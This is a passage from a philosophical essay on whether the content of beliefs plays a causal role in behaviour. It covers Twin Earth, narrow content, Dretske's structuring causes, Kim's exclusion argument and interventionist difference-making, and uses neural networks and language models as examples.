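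Stages of training are a harder case, because an identity between the belief and one exact setting of the weights would last for only a single step of training. But researchers can describe the state less exactly. Lewis imagines two calculators that differ only in a switch, which selects the register that holds the number carried from one column to the next. He advises against saying that carrying seventeen is a state of register A in one machine and of register B in the other. If we include the switch in the description, the same state has the role of carrying seventeen in both. Similarly, rearranging the four hidden units of Network A, along with their connections and biases, does not change its outputs. The units can be arranged in 24 ways, but it would be silly to count these as 24 ways of storing "Dogs have fur".

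An identity could therefore cover many stages of training, or many models, if one description fits them all and is still informative about how they work. "Whatever makes the network accept that dogs have fur" fits every network that accepts this, but it only restates part of the belief's role. Whether a better description exists is an empirical question, and philosophers such as Bechtel, Mundale, Shapiro and Polger have asked the same question about brains.

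It is also unclear which population a model belongs to. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, says that we should work out a being's beliefs from facts about it alone only if it is unique. Suppose a company trains a copy of a model further, and a state that used to lead to the answer "Austin" now leads to "Houston". If the copy still belongs with the original, Lewis's theory implies that it may have kept its old belief and now acts on it strangely, as the madman does with his pain. If the copy is its own kind, the state has a new role and may be a different belief. To predict the copy's next answer, we need to know what the state does in that copy now, so the useful identity for that purpose is one limited to a single model at a single stage of training.

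## The case that content does no explanatory work

Suppose neuroscientists find the state that plays the role of the woman's belief about rain, and confirm that it made her pick up the umbrella. We could still ask whether it had this effect because it was about rain. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske describes a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. Her words have a meaning, but a note of the same pitch and volume would have shattered the glass even if the words had meant something else or nothing. Some philosophers worry that beliefs work the same way, causing actions while what they are about makes no difference.

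### The formality condition

In *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, a chapter of his 1983 book, Stich imagines a small screen in someone's head that displays a sentence for everything she believes. If a surgeon could remove the screen without changing what she thought or did, the sentences would be idle by-products. But suppose an "inference device" scans the screen, finds "All Italians love pasta" and "Sven is an Italian", and adds "Sven loves pasta". The sentences now have effects, since covering either of the first two would stop the inference. Even so, the device only has to match strings of letters, so it would add the same sentence if "pasta" meant opera.

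In "Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology" (1980, reprinted in Haugeland's *Mind Design*), Fodor argues that if mental processes are computational, they respond only to the form of mental representations (roughly, their shape) and not to their meaning, reference or truth. He calls this the formality condition. One of his examples is Terry Winograd's program that discussed a set of blocks and rearranged them on request. The blocks did not exist, but Winograd had set up the computer's memory as it would have been if they did. Everything the program "believed" was therefore false, and it ran just as well as it would have with real blocks.

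Fodor also has an argument that doesn't depend on computers. The rules "take an umbrella if it is raining" and "take an umbrella if you believe it is raining" differ, because you might be wrong about the weather. But you would try to follow them in the same way, since all you can do to follow the first is form the best belief you can and act on it. Nobody could act on the rule "take an umbrella if it is raining, whether or not you believe it is".

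Neural networks also satisfy a version of the condition. A unit's total is the same whether an incoming activation of 0.5 has to do with rain or with Texas. The worry about content requires only that each step depend on the numbers and not on what they stand for. It doesn't require inner sentences, so it still applies even though, as Stich remarks, neither his own account of computation nor Fodor's fits connectionist networks comfortably.

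Fodor suggested that two thoughts of the same kind differ in content only if they also differ in form, at least where the difference affects behaviour. Content would then still matter to behaviour, by way of form. Suppose John wants to meet a particular woman who lives next door, but he thinks she is in Latvia. We wouldn't expect him to knock on his neighbour's door, as we would if he thought of her as the woman next door. The two ways of thinking of her differ in content, and Fodor can say that they have different effects because they also differ in form. This answer faces a problem if two people can have thoughts with the same form but different contents.

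### Twin Earth

Putnam (1975) describes such a case in *The meaning of 'meaning'*. Twin Earth is a planet almost exactly like ours, except that its lakes and taps contain a different compound, abbreviated XYZ, instead of H₂O. XYZ looks and tastes like water, and the people there call it "water". In 1750 no chemist on either planet could have told the two liquids apart, so Oscar on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had the same feelings and the same words running through their heads. Yet Oscar's word "water" referred to H₂O and his double's to XYZ. Putnam concluded that what is in a speaker's head doesn't settle what the speaker's words refer to.

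Someone could reply that XYZ is simply another kind of water, and Fodor allows that this may be right. Putnam's example of trees is harder to dismiss. Putnam admits that he can't tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two are exactly the same. His word "elm" still refers to elms, because he shares a language with people who use it for elms. If the two words were swapped on Twin Earth, his double would mean beeches by "elm", though nothing in their heads need differ.

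Putnam's examples are about words, but philosophers soon applied them to thoughts. In "Individualism and the Mental" (1979), Tyler Burge described a man who believes that the arthritis in his joints has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis affects only joints. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same bodily history, in a community that also uses "arthritis" for certain pains in the thigh. There he would have had a different belief, which might have been true. The view that content depends partly on things outside the thinker is called externalism. *Content, Mental* reports that Burge thinks it holds for practically every thought we can put into words. Others think content depends on history as well as surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* mentions the teleological theories of Millikan and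 David Papineau, on which a state's content depends on what natural selection or learning shaped it to do.

### The argument, and Stich's syntactic theory

These points combine into an argument:

1. The causes of a system's behaviour at any moment are local to the system. They consist of its internal state and the signals reaching it.
2. The content of its states depends partly on its surroundings and its history, so two systems in the same internal state can have states with different contents.
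3. Therefore content is not among the causes of its behaviour.

Stich published a very similar argument in 1978 and restates it in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, reprinted in 2011. His first premise is that psychologists should explain behaviour only by properties that a person's current internal physical state determines. To support his second premise, he imagines an exact copy of himself in a far corner of the universe who says "Eisenhower played golf". The copy's belief is about some other statesman. Stich therefore believes that Eisenhower played golf and his copy doesn't, although their internal physical states are the same, so psychologists shouldn't use that belief to explain behaviour. Stich notes that this implies only that a science of behaviour has no use for beliefs as common sense describes them, not that beliefs don't exist.

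In *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), Stich proposed that such a science could use a "syntactic theory of the mind" instead. Under this theory, psychologists match brain states with strings of symbols so that the causal links between the states mirror formal relations between the strings. For example, the states matched with "if P then Q" and "P" typically cause the state matched with "Q". Psychologists don't need to say what P and Q mean. A state's syntax depends on how the state interacts with others, so it can't be identified by examining that state alone.

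Stich supported the syntactic theory with the case of Mrs T. The assassination of President McKinley in 1901 had shocked her as a young woman, and she often talked about it in later life. In old age she gradually lost her memory. Shortly before her death she could still say that McKinley had been assassinated, but she no longer knew what an assassination was, or whether McKinley was alive or dead. Most people hesitate to say that she still believed he had been assassinated, and it isn't clear what she believed instead. Yet if someone had told her that McKinley is buried in Ohio if he was assassinated, she might have concluded that he is buried in Ohio. A syntactic theory covers this inference as easily as anyone else's. To explain it by content, we would first have to say what she believed, and we can't. Stich expected the same difficulty with young children and with people from very different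 cultures.

This is a good argument that some laws of thought are easier to state without content, but it doesn't show that all of them are. Egan (1989) argues that content-based theories easily explain many regularities in behaviour that Stich's theory seems unable to explain. In Pylyshyn's example, people leave a building when they smell smoke, hear an alarm or get a phone call telling them to leave, and what they seem to share is a belief that they are in danger from fire. Stich can say that within one person all these routes lead to the same inner sentence. But if an English speaker and a Japanese speaker have different inner codes, he needs another way to say what they share.

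### Narrow content

A common reply is to accept the argument for ordinary content and look for another kind of content that two exact copies must share. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content*, philosophers took up this project because the Twin Earth arguments had convinced many of them that ordinary content is "broad".

Fodor had already described cases that show what they were after. Suppose Sam and Misha each think "I'm ill". Their thoughts are about different people, and one may be true and the other false. But each of them goes to bed, and to explain why they behave alike we need some sense in which they think the same thing. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor proposed that the narrow content of a thought is a function from contexts to ordinary contents. If $n$ is the narrow content of Oscar's thought that water is wet, then

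$$n(\text{Earth}) = \text{H}_2\text{O is wet}, \qquad n(\text{Twin Earth}) = \text{XYZ is wet}$$

Oscar and his double have the same $n$. The environment matters only when we apply the function, so the second premise of the argument doesn't hold for $n$ itself.

Critics complained that narrow content isn't really content, partly because there seems to be no way to say what it is. Stich doesn't think this is a serious problem, because we could easily construct a vocabulary for it. He objects that narrow content would be no more useful than broad content, since psychologists who sorted mental states by it would be unable to state many of their generalisations. Fodor himself came to think he could do without narrow content, arguing in *The Elm and the Expert* (1994) that cases like Twin Earth are too rare to stop psychologists from stating laws about broad content.

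Narrow content also faces an objection from Ned Block if, as some of its defenders think, it consists in a state's functional role. As Crane explains in *Mental Causation and Mental Reality*, a cause has its effects because of only some of its properties. A red-hot poker burns your hand because it is hot, not because it is red. In *Can the mind change the world?* (1990), Block asks whether a functional property could ever produce effects as the heat does. A sleeping pill is dormitive if it has some property that makes people sleep. That property is the pill's chemistry, so its dormitivity seems to add nothing. If having a certain content is just being in some state that leads to certain other thoughts and actions, it seems equally unable to cause them.

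Block allows an exception. Reading on the packet that the pill is dormitive might make you sleepy before the drug acts. But then the effect comes from your recognising the property, and nobody thinks the woman has to recognise the functional role of her belief before it can make her act.

Lewis accepted a conclusion like Block's when he denied that the property shared by humans and Martians in pain causes anything. We can accept it too and still find functional properties informative. If someone falls asleep at a lecture and you learn that she had taken a dormitive pill, you can infer that the speaker wasn't to blame, but not how the pill worked. Block's objection concerns properties that consist in having certain effects, and is separate from the exclusion argument, which applies to every higher-level property.

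### Burge on vision

In "Individualism and Psychology" (1986), Burge rejected the idea that psychologists should ignore a person's surroundings when they classify mental states. He argued that they already take those surroundings into account, and that Marr's theory of vision shows this. Marr assumes that sudden changes in light intensity usually come from the edges of objects, and he treats the states that such changes produce as representing edges.

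Burge imagines a creature whose visual system enters a certain state when it sees thin shadows. Occasionally a crack of the same size produces the same state, and the creature mistakes the crack for a shadow. He then imagines the same creature growing up in a world with different optical laws, where only cracks produce that state. Burge thinks Marr would say the state represents shadows in the first world and cracks in the second, though the creature is internally the same in both.

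In *Must psychology be individualistic*, Egan argues that Burge's arguments, including his appeal to Marr's practice, don't show that psychology depends on the surroundings in this way. She also rejects Fodor's claim that every science classifies things by their internal properties. She thinks psychologists don't have to classify states internally but probably will, given what they are trying to explain. In *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (1999), she adds that states classified by their form can help explain things described by their relation to the world. For example, a theory can explain how a creature sees edges while classifying the creature's inner states without mentioning edges.

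Even if Burge is right about Marr, a property can be useful for classifying a state without being responsible for its effects. For example, a burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, and classifying burns by their causes helps doctors advise patients. But the pain comes from the damaged skin, so an identical burn from a lamp would hurt just as much.

### Dretske's triggering and structuring causes

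Dretske looked for the effects of content further back in time. He distinguishes the *triggering* cause, which sets off an event, from the *structuring* cause, which explains why that trigger has that effect. When you press a key and the cursor moves, your keypress is the triggering cause, and the structuring cause is whatever connected the key to the cursor, such as the work of the machine's designers.

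To see how this could give content something to do, imagine a robot with two units connected to a third, which makes it pick up an umbrella whenever its total input is above 3. One unit is active when the sky is dark, and the other when a bus goes past. Both weights start at zero. At the end of each day, a training rule adds 0.1 to the weight of every unit that was active if it rained, and subtracts 0.1 if it stayed dry. If a unit is active on $n$ days, and it rains on a share $p$ of them, its weight ends up as

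$$w = 0.1\,n\,(2p - 1)$$

Suppose that it rains on half of all days, and that each unit is active on 100 days. It rains on 80 of the dark days, so the dark-sky unit ends up with a weight of 6. It rains on 50 of the days with a bus, so the bus unit ends up with a weight of zero. From then on, the robot picks up the umbrella when the sky is dark, whether or not there is a bus.

This morning's dark sky is the triggering cause of the robot's arm movement. The structuring cause is that the dark-sky unit's activity carried information about rain during training. The bus unit's activity carried no such information, so training gave it no control over the arm. Dretske adds that such training gives a state the function of indicating something, and the state can then be wrong. If the sky is dark but it doesn't rain, the unit has misrepresented the weather.

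Dretske can agree that the present causes of the arm's movement are all inside the robot. But he takes behaviour to be the whole process in which an inner state produces a movement, not the movement alone. Explaining the robot's behaviour therefore means explaining why this state produces this movement, and part of the explanation is that the state carried information about rain. The same could be true of the woman, if she learned as a child to link dark skies with umbrellas.

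The main objection is that this explains how the robot came to have its weights, not what it does now. Suppose an accident in a scrapyard produces a second robot with weights of 6 and zero. It has never been trained, but it picks up umbrellas on the same mornings as the first. Or suppose someone moves the trained robot to a city where smog darkens the sky and it hardly ever rains. The unit no longer carries information about rain, but the robot goes on picking up the umbrella until further training changes the weight. In both cases the present weight is enough to explain the movement. Carrying information about rain had its effect during training, when it produced the trained robot's weight.

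Dretske can fairly reply that "why does it take an umbrella when the sky is dark?" is often a question about history. If you asked why a guide dog stops at kerbs, its training would be a good answer. This sort of explanation also applies to an exact copy of a trained language model, since the copy's weights come from the original's training. But we often explain an action by a belief the person has only just formed. Someone who hears that her brother is in hospital may drive there at once, though she was never trained to respond to that belief with that journey. Dretske would have to explain the journey by combining many older links, and his simple cases don't show how.

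### Shea on success and failure

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), the philosopher Nicholas Shea instead thinks that content explains why a system succeeds or fails at what it does. On his account, an outcome is one of a system's functions if the system produces it reliably in varied circumstances and something such as natural selection or learning has stabilised it. The system's inner states get their content from relations to the world that help it achieve those outcomes, such as the correlation between the robot's dark-sky unit and rain.

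If the trained robot meets another hundred dark days with the same weather as the first hundred, it picks up the umbrella every time. It needs the umbrella on 80 of those days and carries it for nothing on the other 20. The weights and activations are the same on all hundred days, so they can't explain the difference. According to Shea, the robot succeeds on the 80 days because its unit represents the weather correctly, and fails on the other 20 because the unit misrepresents the weather.

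This answers the argument without disputing that the causes of movement are local. We usually want to know why someone stayed dry or missed the train, not which way her arm moved, and explaining those outcomes involves both her and her surroundings. The scrapyard robot starts with no functions, so on Shea's account it can't yet represent anything correctly or incorrectly, though it could acquire functions by learning.

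A sceptic can object that the weather explains the difference without appeal to representation. On the 80 days, it rained and the robot had an umbrella, while the other 20 were dry. For a device this simple, that seems to me a complete explanation. Shea's account is more useful for systems with several inner steps. Rats, for example, can reach food by a route they have never taken. To explain this, we have to say how an estimate of the rat's location combines with stored information about the food's location to give a direction that leads there, and a list of separate correlations doesn't do that. It is still debatable whether the explanation needs content or only the correlations and the calculation.

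### Egan's gloss

Egan thinks an explanation needs only the correlations and the calculation, but that we still have good reasons to ascribe content, because doing so is useful for some purpose. Her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* summarises her 2025 book. She denies that there is any special relation between a mental state and what it represents, and holds that the same state could have had a different content or none.

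Egan treats the mathematical function that a mechanism computes as the essential part of a computational theory. One of her examples is a theory by Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise, which says that the brain guides reaching partly by subtracting vectors. If your hand is at (10, 5) and a cup is at (30, 20), the difference is (20, 15), which gives the direction and distance to move. The theory matches patterns of neural activity with the inputs and outputs of the subtraction, and it succeeds if this correctly describes how the patterns cause one another. Egan calls the numbers or vectors matched with these patterns their mathematical contents. She sees little point in asking whether the neurons really represent those vectors. Describing them that way follows from saying that the mechanism subtracts, and saying that it subtracts is a compact way of describing its causal organisation.

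The same subtraction could guide a crane or a ship, so the theory also has to explain why it helps you pick up a cup. Egan calls this part of the theory the ecological component. It consists of general facts about the organism's normal environment, such as reliable correlations between inner states and the positions of things. She thinks that the theory, with these facts included, fully explains how you reach the cup.

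Ordinary content, such as "the cup is over there", belongs to what Egan calls a gloss. We start by asking how people know where things are, which is a question about content. The theory explains this in terms of causes and mathematics. The gloss connects the question to the theory by letting us count some runs of the process as accurate and others as mistakes. It can also vary with our purposes. A state in a frog's brain correlates with flies, with food, and with small dark moving things. Egan says a theorist may interpret it as meaning any of these, depending on whether she is studying the frog's place in its environment, its survival, or the mechanism by which it catches prey. Putnam treats his own Twin Earth example similarly in *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'* (1982). He would translate the Twin Earth word as "water", and whether he added a footnote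 about XYZ would depend on why he was translating.

On Egan's view, the argument is right that content plays no causal role, but this gives us no reason to stop talking about content. Researchers could still learn a great deal that matters by trying to read beliefs and goals from the activations of language models, a project Chalmers (2025) defends in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. But on this view they would be finding a useful way to describe the model's workings, not an additional property that causes them.

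Wolfgang, a reader of the blog, objected that content comes first in this account, because we can't decide which correlations matter until we have described the mechanism as one for catching prey, which is already an interpretation. Egan agrees that we use such descriptions to pick out what we want to explain, but denies that the explanation must use them too. She seems right, because when a child asks why the sun "goes to bed", an astronomer can explain the sunset without describing it that way.

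Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, find it hard to combine Egan's pragmatic view of content with her realism about the vehicles that carry it. One difficulty is that a brain contains countless patterns of activity, and researchers often choose which to study by what they seem to represent. Egan can reply that this is only how researchers find the vehicles. They can then test separately whether those patterns are real parts of the causal process by altering them.

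Egan's account is harder to apply to the people who supply the gloss. If the frog's state means "fly" only relative to a theorist's purposes, we can ask what gives those purposes their content. Egan means her account to cover ordinary beliefs and desires too, so she can't say that human purposes have their content in some more basic way. She can say that they also have content only relative to a gloss, and that a gloss is something people do, with causes like anything else. That is consistent, much as an eliminativist can consistently make assertions without believing them. But it means that whether the woman at the window was thinking about rain depends partly on why someone wants to know, and most people would say she was thinking about rain whether or not anyone asked.

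## Whether neural causes leave mental causes anything to do

Even if a belief's content causes nothing, the state that carries the content might still cause behaviour. Kim's exclusion argument challenges the causal role of the whole state. Signals in the woman's nerves were enough to close her fingers round the umbrella, so it is hard to see what her belief about rain contributed. The argument also bears on whether she has the belief at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* mentions the "Eleatic Principle", which holds that to exist is to have causal powers. Anyone who accepts this principle and concludes that beliefs cause nothing is committed to eliminativism, even if they find no fault in folk psychology.

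### Six claims that can't all be true

Kim set out the argument in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998) and *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005). It turns on six claims, each of which many philosophers find plausible:

1. Mental properties are distinct from physical properties.
2. Mental properties depend on physical ones, so two people can't differ mentally without differing physically.
3. Every physical effect that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
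4. If an effect has a sufficient cause, nothing else causes it at the same time, unless it is caused twice over.
5. Mental and physical causes do not systematically cause the same effects twice over.
6. Mental properties cause physical effects.

The claim that mental states depend on brain states extends the problem from movements to thoughts. Suppose the woman's belief that it will rain makes her worry about the washing on the line. The belief can do this only by causing the brain state on which the worry depends, but that brain state already has a sufficient physical cause.

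The usual example of an effect caused twice over is a firing squad in which two bullets hit the prisoner at once and either alone would have killed him. Few people think that every human action results from such a coincidence. A mental state and the neural state that implements it differ from the two bullets because the neural state can't occur without the mental one.

Lewis and Kim himself give up the claim that mental properties are distinct. If the woman's belief is a neural state, there is only one cause. The Victorian biologist T. H. Huxley gave up the claim that mental properties have physical effects, and held that the feeling of willing an act is only a symbol of the brain state that causes the act. Dualists who think that minds act on brains deny that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. Eliminativists avoid the choice because they deny that beliefs exist.

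Fodor and other defenders of an independent psychology are in a harder position. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* describes them as holding that behaviour has both a sufficient physical cause and a distinct mental cause, which the exclusion principle (the fourth claim) forbids. Fodor takes each particular thought to be a brain event, but this doesn't help him, because we can still ask which of the event's properties caused the behaviour, just as we could ask which properties of the soprano's note broke the glass.

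According to *What's Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism?* (2023), Kim assumed that there are mental causes and concluded that we should reject nonreductive physicalism, the view that mental properties depend on physical ones without being identical with them.

### Genes and computer programs

If the argument works for beliefs, it seems to work for most of what scientists call causes. A biologist may say that a gene made a pea plant tall, and a programmer may say that a computer froze because its program was stuck in a loop. Yet chemistry was enough to make the plant grow, and voltages were enough to freeze the screen. Most people would suspect a mistake in an argument that implied genes and loops cause nothing.

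Kim answered in 1998 that the argument applies to a property and whatever realises it in the same object, not to a whole and its parts. A table with a mass of ten kilograms can do things that none of its parts can, because no part has that mass. But a stretch of DNA counts as a gene because of the job it does, so the gene and the DNA are the same object. Kim recommends identifying the two, as he did for pain, so that this gene is this stretch of DNA and has all its causal powers.

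In "Do Causal Powers Drain Away?" (2003), Ned Block objected that a table depends on its atoms, the atoms depend on smaller particles, and physics may have no bottom level. If each level took over the causal work of the level above, causal powers might drain away altogether. Kim replied in 2005 that identities prevent this. If having a mass of ten kilograms just is having parts whose masses add up to ten kilograms, there is only one property, so no separate lower-level property can take over its causal work.

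Genes and loops therefore remain causes, but "stuck in a loop" no longer names a single cause that operates in every make of computer. A loop makes one computer freeze because, in that computer, it is a certain pattern of voltages. Kim applied the same account to beliefs and desires. He thought we could reduce them through their causal roles, and that only the felt qualities of experience were irreducible.

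### The cracked flask

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit give higher-level properties a role in explanation without disputing what Kim says about causes. In "Program Explanation" (1990), they describe a closed flask that cracks as the water inside it boils. The crack began where one molecule's momentum broke a bond in the glass, but the water's temperature ensured that some molecule would have enough momentum to break a bond. Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature *programs* for the crack, much as a computer program ensures a result that the circuits produce.

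The woman's belief and desire might program for her taking the umbrella in the same way, by ensuring that she is in one of the many neural states that would move her arm. Citing them gives us information that a list of her nerve signals would not, namely that she would have taken the umbrella even if her neurons had fired rather differently. This is probably all a psychologist needs from an explanation. But on this account only the neural state produces the movement, so it won't satisfy anyone who wants the belief to produce it.

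### Sophie the pigeon

Stephen Yablo thinks the mental state is often the better candidate for the cause. In "Mental Causation" (1992), he describes a pigeon called Sophie, trained to peck only at red things, who pecks at a scarlet target. The target's being scarlet was sufficient for the peck, so the exclusion principle implies that its being red did nothing. But its being red seems to be the better candidate for the cause, since Sophie would have pecked at any other shade of red.

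Yablo says redness is proportional to Sophie's pecking. A cause should be proportional to its effect, including enough to bring it about and nothing superfluous. Yablo makes this exact in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* with the idea of screening off. A candidate cause $x$ screens off another candidate $y$ if the effect would still have happened had $x$ occurred without $y$. Redness screens off scarlet because Sophie would still have pecked if the target had been red but not scarlet. Being coloured does not screen off redness, because she would have ignored a blue target. Similarly, if you would still have winced had your pain involved slightly different neurons, the pain is more proportional to the wince than your exact brain state is.

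Yablo takes a brain state to be a specific way of being in a mental state, as scarlet is a specific way of being red. *Crimson brain, red mind* argues that the comparison fails. For example, different shades of one colour must be incompatible, so nothing can be both scarlet and crimson all over, but the relation between mental and physical properties doesn't meet this requirement. The objection damages Yablo's account of how minds relate to brains, but one can accept proportionality without that account.

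### A monkey's intention

*Mental Causation and Neural Mechanisms* (Woodward, 2008) discusses experiments in which Richard Andersen and his colleagues at Caltech recorded from individual neurons in monkeys' parietal reach region, an area that encodes plans to reach for particular things. They wanted to help paralysed people control devices by intending to move. A computer program used the recordings to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and it was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

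The program worked from average firing rates. Twenty spikes in half a second give the same average whether they are evenly spaced or come in two bursts, which means many detailed firing patterns can implement the same intended reach.

On Woodward's interventionist theory, $X$ causes $Y$ if some intervention on $X$ would change $Y$. An intervention is a change to $X$ that affects $Y$ only through $X$. Doctors come close to this when they toss a coin to decide who gets a drug, so that the patients who get it don't differ systematically from the rest in any other way. Suppose a monkey reaches for fruit on its left. If we could swap its exact firing pattern for another with the same averages, it would still reach left. If we swapped in a pattern that implements an intention to reach right, it would reach right. So to control the monkey's arm, we need to control its intention and can ignore the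 finer detail.

The recordings alone don't establish this. Average firing rates predict two reaches in three, so the exact timing of spikes may still matter, and recording from a neuron doesn't show what would happen if someone intervened on it. Woodward's conclusion holds if the detailed firing patterns are interchangeable.

### Two conditions and five firing patterns

List and Menzies (2009), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, turned the idea into a test. A property $F$ makes the difference to a property $G$ if two statements are true:

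$$F \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} G, \qquad \neg F \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} \neg G$$

These statements mean that $G$ would be present if $F$ were present, and absent if $F$ were absent. To evaluate each statement, we look at the situations most similar to the actual one. If $F$ and $G$ are both actually present, we also look at situations that differ from the actual one only in minor ways.

Suppose a drug cures an illness at doses of 150 mg and above, and a patient recovers after taking 150 mg. Taking at least 150 mg made the difference. Taking more than 50 mg didn't make the difference, because similar patients stay ill on 100 mg, and taking exactly 150 mg didn't either, because 200 mg would also have cured her.

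We can apply the same test to two imaginary monkeys. Each formed an intention to reach left, implemented by firing pattern L1, and then reached left. The table shows what each would have done with other firing patterns.

| Firing pattern | Intention | What monkey A does | What monkey B does |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (actual) | reach left | reaches left | reaches left |
| L2 | reach left | reaches left | stays still |
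| L3 | reach left | reaches left | stays still |
| R1 | reach right | reaches right | reaches right |
| R2 | reach right | reaches right | reaches right |

Monkey A reaches left whenever it intends to and never otherwise, so its intention makes the difference. The neural state L1 was sufficient for the reach but didn't make the difference, because without it the monkey would most likely have had L2 or L3 and reached left anyway. List and Menzies call this *downwards exclusion*, because the mental cause excludes the neural one. In monkey B, L1 makes the difference and the intention doesn't, because the monkey might have had the same intention and stayed still. This is the *upwards exclusion* that Kim expected.

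Both can also pass. Suppose that L2 and L3 are too unusual in monkey B to count when we ask what it does with this intention, but are still the likeliest alternatives to L1. Then the monkey reaches left in every situation that counts as having the intention, and would not have reached left without the intention or without L1. List and Menzies prove that a mental state and its realiser both make the difference to some behaviour exactly when:

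- the behaviour occurs in all the closest situations with the mental state;
- it is absent from all the closest situations without the mental state; and
- it is absent from all the closest situations without that realiser in which the mental state is still present.

So we can't settle the matter by thinking about the concept of a cause. In *Difference-making, Closure, and Exclusion*, Weslake distinguishes two exclusion principles. One is that a sufficient neural state excludes a mental cause, and monkey A is a counterexample to it. The other, that a mental state and its realiser can't both make the difference, is true of some systems and false of others.

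The verdict on monkey A depends on which situations count as similar, because it assumes that without L1 the monkey would have had L2 or L3. If R1 had been the nearest alternative, L1 would have passed the test as well. List and Menzies defend the assumption on the grounds that scientists who study higher-level causes usually expect them to have the same effects however they are realised. A supporter of Kim could say that this builds the conclusion into the test. Shapiro, in *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, agrees with List and Menzies that Kim relies on a questionable idea of causation, but thinks they put too much weight on whether a property's effects depend on how it is realised. To be a cause, the woman's belief has to make a difference to what she does. It doesn't need downwards exclusion, so her exact firing pattern may make a difference too.

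List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, applies the two conditions to artificial systems. He asks whether the best explanation of a system's behavior always cites its low-level states, or sometimes cites its representations and goals. For example, rewording the question about Dallas would change many of the language model's activations. If the model still answered "Austin" whenever the pattern for Texas was present, and stopped when it was absent, then that pattern, rather than the exact set of activations, would make the difference to its answer.

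### Production

*Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective* (Woodward, 2007) divides philosophers' theories of causation into two main groups: difference-making theories, on which an effect depends on its cause, and causal-process theories, on which a physical process connects the two. Kim's view was closer to the second group. He said that the problem of mental causation is about production, in which a cause generates its effect, and that production is a stronger relation than dependence. He could therefore accept every verdict in the table and still deny that the table shows what moved the monkey's arm.

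List and Menzies complain that Kim never explains what he means by "production". If it means only that the cause guarantees the effect in a wide range of circumstances, then production isn't causation. A man who takes contraceptive pills is certain not to get pregnant, but the pills don't cause this.

Kim might say instead that a cause produces its effect by passing on energy or force. Jonathan Schaffer's "Causes Need Not Be Physically Connected to Their Effects" (2004) gives a counterexample. A nerve signal makes a muscle contract by setting off a chemical change that removes a block, and the muscle then uses energy it had already stored. If causes had to supply the energy, the signals in the woman's motor nerves would not have caused her fingers to close either. Kim needs a kind of production that neurons have and beliefs lack, and nobody has yet described one that clearly fits.

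### Changing the intention and not the neurons

In *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, Baumgartner recalls his earlier argument that Woodward's theory, which some philosophers hoped would let experimenters establish mental causation, is incompatible with nonreductive physicalism. An intervention on the monkey's intention has to affect its arm only through the intention. But nobody can change the intention without changing the neurons on which it depends, and the neurons also affect the arm. If the neurons are a cause distinct from the intention, every attempt to intervene on the intention is like a drug trial in which everyone who gets the new drug also gets an old one that treats the same illness. No proper intervention is possible, so by Woodward's definition the intention isn't a cause.

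Woodward replied in "Interventionism and Causal Exclusion" (2015) by revising the definition so that experimenters should hold other causes fixed, but not the states on which the supposed cause depends. We control for the old drug because patients could take it without the new one, and it might then cause the cure. But the firing pattern that implements an intention can't occur without that intention, so changing the intention while keeping every neuron the same is impossible, according to nonreductive physicalists.

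The revision is reasonable, but it limits what experiments can show. Under it, every change to the intention comes with a change to the neurons, so no experiment could distinguish a monkey whose intention helps to move its arm from one whose neurons alone cause the movement while the intention merely accompanies them. Woodward can answer that these are the same possibility, because being a cause is just making the right kind of difference. Kim thought causation required something more, so further data about monkeys would not have changed his mind.

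### Which alternatives count

List and Menzies's test has an awkward result for the drug. It implies that a dose of exactly 150 mg didn't cause the patient's recovery, though her doctor would happily say that it did. Shapiro and Sober's "Against Proportionality" (2012) makes a similar complaint. Suppose that one quantity depends on another by a rule such as

$$Y = (X-3)(X-22) + 6$$

If $Y$ is 6 both when $X$ is 3 and when $X$ is 22, a strict proportionality requirement forbids us to say that $X$'s being 3 caused $Y$ to be 6. Shapiro and Sober find it implausible to reject the causal claim for that reason.

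Woodward agrees with them. In the Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021), he distinguishes two faults that a causal claim can have. "Sophie pecked because the target was coloured" is false, because it implies that she would peck at any colour. "Sophie pecked because the target was scarlet" omits that other reds would have worked. Omissions vary in size, and they make a claim less useful but not false. On this view, the woman's belief and her exact firing pattern both caused her to take the umbrella, but we learn more from the belief about when she would have taken it.

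This also undercuts Thomas Bontly's objection that proportionality reflects how we use language and has nothing to do with causation itself. Even if Bontly is right, Woodward now relies on interventions, rather than proportionality, to decide which causal claims are true.

Laura Franklin-Hall's objection, in "High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'" (2016), is harder to meet. She argues that the theory favours higher-level explanations only if we have already chosen suitable variables. Suppose we describe Sophie's targets with a variable that has just two values, scarlet and cyan. She pecks at scarlet and ignores cyan, so scarlet matches her pecking perfectly. Woodward can say that this variable omits what she does with crimson and green. But if the best explanation omitted nothing, it would have to mention everything that could make her peck, such as an electric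 current in the right part of her brain. "The target was red or a current was flowing" is more complete than "the target was red", but hardly anyone would prefer it.

Woodward asks only that a claim represent the dependencies it should, so someone has to decide which those are. But part of the answer to Kim doesn't depend on that decision, because L1, L2 and L3 all lead to the same reach, and R1 and R2 lead to a different one, however we group monkey A's firing patterns.

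### Whether it matters what the state is about

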